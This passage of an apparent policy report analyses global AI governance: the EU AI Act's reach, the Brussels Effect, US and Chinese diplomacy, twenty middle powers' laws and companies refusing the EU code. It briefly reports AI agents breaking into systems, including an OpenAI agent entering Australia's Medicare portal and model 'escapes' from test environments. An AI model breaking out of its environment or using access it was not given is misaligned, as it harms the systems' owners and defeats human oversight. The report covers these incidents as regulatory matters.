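The Act's coverage of models that a company is still testing is disputed. Some lawyers say that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official said that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, predicts legal battles over this broad reading. If the Commission wins them, European regulators could apply the Act to a failed experiment in a Californian laboratory, although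 no American voted for the law.

European rules can also spread to places where the EU has no authority, because companies sometimes follow them everywhere rather than pay to run two systems. Scholars call this the Brussels Effect. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. It led companies to rebuild the way they store and process personal data, and they then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other markets.

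*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* describes a debate over whether the AI Act will spread in the same way. Christoph (2026) doubts it will, because the expensive part is building the model, and a developer can sell the same model everywhere with different paperwork. The developer could give European customers a full set of risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum, at little extra cost. Iradukunda (2025) argues that companies that sign the EU's code will in practice follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive.

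Each argument may be right about a different part of the law, and countries outside the EU could get some of its protection without any of the oversight. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents to satisfy European officials, users in Nigeria will probably get the same refusals, but Nigerian officials won't automatically get the report on how often the refusals fail.

American critics regard the EU's reach as a cost to their own industry. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that foreign fines and compliance costs divert billions from the companies that build frontier models, and that China will fill the gap. But these costs are a poor argument for joining declarations, because endorsing every summit text would not have given the United States a vote in the European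 Parliament.

### Who decides that a model is too dangerous

In most countries, the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and even California and the EU let developers set their own thresholds. Governments can intervene in a few places. The European AI Office can demand changes to a model on the EU market, and Chinese regulators say developers should complete registration and review before offering a service to the public. The United States has no licensing law, but in June 2026 it used export controls to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models.

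A country without a say in these decisions may lose access to a model that its own officials would have allowed. Even countries that had joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, lost access in June. Participants in the July discussion said some companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or afford.

A state may also be harmed by a model that others considered safe enough to run. Australia had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and was a founding member of the network of safety institutes. Neither gave Australia any say over the OpenAI agent that broke into its Medicare portal, or even prompt notice of the breach.

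Almost every government therefore has no say in how much risk is acceptable, whatever agreements it has signed. That would change if UN members acted on the September call by creating a body that met when models crossed agreed thresholds. For now, the developers and the few governments with power over them decide.

### The argument that American absence helps China

Wong and Fedasiuk made the most developed case against staying out in May 2026, two months before China launched its AI organisation, WAICO. They start by noting that governments are still defining norms and standards for AI. A country that sets standards can strengthen its technological lead and give its companies an advantage abroad. China has been making proposals, including a 2024 plan to help other countries build AI skills. It presents itself to developing countries as a provider of public goods, while the United States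 remains wary of multilateral meetings.

Wong and Fedasiuk expect Chinese standards to spread along with cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. If more countries write Chinese preferences into their rules, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell there because they already comply at home. American companies will face extra costs, delays and political dilemmas, such as whether to change a model's answers about a disputed border. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that China's diplomacy may be more performance than substance, but think it earns goodwill anyway. They conclude that the United States should help write multilateral rules and stop treating all of them as limits on its sovereignty.

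WAICO's growth since then fits their description of China's ambitions, but their prediction about costs has less support. WAICO has not yet announced any duties for developers, so American companies have no WAICO rules to comply with. In the short run, Washington's own restriction in June was a more direct threat to American sales abroad. The spread of Chinese models also depends heavily on price and availability, which American diplomats can't change by attending more meetings.

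Wong and Fedasiuk see American absence as the problem, while ITIF shares their fear of China but objects to the rules themselves. A government persuaded by both would have to join international talks to keep the resulting rules light, which is roughly what the United States did at the G20.

### How powerful states shape texts they might refuse

The main reply to Wong and Fedasiuk is that a powerful state can reject one text and still influence the next. The United States rejected the Paris summit statement, and MeriTalk observed that the New Delhi Declaration a year later used wording close to the American position.

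In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) reported on 1 September that a White House official had said the United States would press other G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. A day later, all the members endorsed the Carolina Principles. Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, called this a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley, though the wording of the Principles leaves room for new regulators.

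Both cases show that a state whose support matters can set terms for joining. They don't prove that staying out works, because the United States took part in both. It endorsed the New Delhi text, and it hosted the G20 meeting and proposed the guidelines. The September call is better evidence that states can influence a text without signing it. Its organisers softened the wording partly in the hope that the United States and China, which had not signed, would join later.

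Few other states have this kind of power. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the UN's scientific panel on AI, but a summit host would be very unlikely to rewrite a declaration to regain its support.

Joining can also lend legitimacy to rules that a government dislikes. The EU had reservations at the G20 meeting, where the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen warned of new threats from AI, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Because the EU still joined the consensus, the American commerce secretary could announce that every member had agreed. Staying out would have prevented that announcement, but it would also have caused an open quarrel with Washington.

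The United States applied the same logic to the UN panel when it voted against the panel's appointment. Two of the panel's experts are American nonetheless, so a government's opposition to a scientific body does not necessarily keep its country's scientists from serving on it.

The demonstrated losses to the United States and China are therefore small. The United States could not stop the UN panel, and China had no part in the Seoul ministers' statement or in founding the institutes' network, but neither country has visibly been forced to change its policy as a result. The larger losses are still predictions. For example, American companies might face Chinese-style rules abroad, or Chinese models might fail tests that China did not help to write. These predictions could still prove correct, because an established standard is hard to replace.

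The forums may lose more than the great powers that stay out of them. Participants in the July discussion agreed that American engagement would improve any multilateral forum's chances of progress. They also doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

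### Countries outside every initiative

Most governments never had the choice the United States had in Paris. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. It found that only seven countries had taken part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

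Some of these countries might have been admitted if they had asked, since the OECD lets non-members adhere to its principles, but others had no realistic way in. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its treaty. Five were Latin American and the other six were rich OECD members. None was from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee in 2025, after the text was final, so an African government that joins the treaty now accepts wording that no African government negotiated.

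Participation has widened considerably since the 2024 count, which found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of the initiatives it covered. The other 75 had joined at least one. Ninety countries have now endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so at least 15 of them were among the 118. The UN's Global Dialogue is open to every member state, and the UN's scientific panel draws on all five regional groups. WAICO gives its mostly developing members a treaty of their own.

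The AI for Good Global Commission first met on 8 July 2026. The UN's telecommunications agency launched it with about 44 members, including the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

Every UN member now belongs to at least one initiative, at least on paper. But the new places are mostly in bodies that discuss AI or share its benefits. The more detailed texts on testing dangerous models still have few authors from poorer countries. Kenya is the main exception. It helped found the institutes' network and joined both WAICO and the September call.

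Non-participants seem to lose influence over what a text covers. The best evidence is that small groups of mostly rich countries, such as the Seoul ministers, concentrated on severe risks, whereas the text that ninety countries endorsed in New Delhi did not. India's choice of theme explains part of the difference. But governments ranked capacity-building first in the UN's consultation too, which suggests that the earlier statements would have had different priorities if more countries had written them.

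Poorer countries have demonstrably lost a place in the drafting. It is reasonable to predict that the resulting tests will miss dangers specific to their languages or institutions, but this has not been shown.

### Rules in twenty middle powers

Countries that can't control how companies build frontier models can still pass laws about how those models are used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* examined how far twenty jurisdictions had done this by 30 July 2026. It calls them AI middle powers because they host no frontier developer but have some influence through their markets, regional standing or laws. The sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru.

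Five researchers read each jurisdiction's laws, guidance and strategies, and outside experts checked the results. The researchers recorded which provisions each jurisdiction had, and which it lacked, in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

| What the study measured | Result |
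|---|---|
| Laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals in scope | 101 |
| Share of provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Jurisdictions active in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with some provision in all four | 11 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in each area | 5 |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU that legally require developers to evaluate their models | 0 |

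The study concludes that these governments agree on the form of regulation but not on how binding it should be. They cover similar subjects, mostly in nonbinding documents. The duties they do impose usually fall on the companies, platforms and public bodies that use AI, which existing regulators already supervise. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models has the power to act on its findings.

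The results also show that other governments have so far adopted the terms of European law more than its obligations. Seventeen of the jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something similar, but only the EU and South Korea let officials bring a model under the rules by designating it or because it passes a capability test. South Korea also requires AI companies to assess and manage risks across the economy. Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Brazil have drafted firm duties for developers or other providers, but none of those bills had passed.

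Taking part in diplomacy has not led to domestic law either. Kenya has provisions in all four areas, but none is legally binding. South Africa has no provisions in any of them, having withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026. Five months later, its president or government joined the call for mandatory testing of frontier models.

The study tests Anton Leicht's argument that middle powers should not expect to constrain frontier developers. He thinks the American government treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that European enforcement against American companies is politically fragile. He therefore thinks governments without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people use AI. The findings partly support this, since most existing duties already fall on users and sellers. But according to the study, countries can also close many gaps at home without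 waiting for an international agreement on which abilities to ban.

The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately and the sample lacks the very poorest countries, so the percentages don't describe the world. The categories also come partly from EU law, which favours the EU. Even so, the finding that no other government requires developers to evaluate their models shows how much the rest of the world relies on decisions made in Washington, Beijing and Brussels, and by the companies themselves.

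### Companies that refused the EU code

Companies can refuse a voluntary text more easily than a poor country can join one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

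In July 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the AI Act. According to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the "over-reach" would hold back frontier models in Europe and stunt European companies that wanted to build on them. By refusing, Meta gave up the code's legal advantages, but it had already had a chance to influence the text by commenting on the drafts.

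A Commission spokesperson responded that the code was voluntary but "a solid benchmark" and warned that companies complying in other ways risked closer scrutiny, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. They showed that it expected a company to have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator. A company that refused to sign is therefore still measured against the code, and must do extra work to show that its own method is equivalent.

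The evidence is mixed on whether companies that stay out face closer scrutiny. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Another set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. Companies that don't talk to the Commission thus seem more likely to receive formal questions. But a company can talk to the Commission without signing the code, and the law requires the training summaries whether or not it signs.

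Nobody has said publicly whether Meta received a request. The news outlet Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and none of them replied.

Refusing one EU code did not keep Meta from signing another a year later, on labelling AI-generated content. Meta announced its decision on 28 July 2026, five days before the labelling duties took effect, according to PPC Land (2026). Companies that don't sign this code must prove that their own labels work equally well, possibly to separate authorities in several countries. Breaking the underlying rules can cost 3 per cent of annual turnover, which for Meta would be nearly $7 billion at its rate of revenue in early 2026. Meta said it signed because it believes people should be able to identify synthetic media.

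Musk's xAI has had more trouble in Europe, but under a different law. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after people used xAI's Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. The investigation was still open in early December.

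The chapters that xAI declined cover transparency and copyright. Signing them would not have exempted X from the Digital Services Act, so the investigation isn't a penalty for staying out. A ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December 2026 and applies to companies whether or not they signed.

The first formal cases under the AI Act may be against companies that signed the whole code. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies in December or January over break-ins by their models during the summer. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent them questions and was assessing their replies. Meta had also disclosed a break-in by one of its models, but Bloomberg did not name it as a target. So far, regulators have paid more attention to harmful incidents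 than to whether a company signed.

The regulator's size may help explain this. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. An office with few investigators will probably look into known break-ins before it examines whether Meta's private methods match a code that Meta never signed.

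The only demonstrated disadvantage for companies that stay out of the code is that they must prove compliance another way. Heavier scrutiny, larger fines and less influence over later versions of the code are still predictions. A Commission case against Meta would test the predictions about scrutiny and fines, because the Commission would have to say whether it accepts a method of managing risk that differs from the code's.
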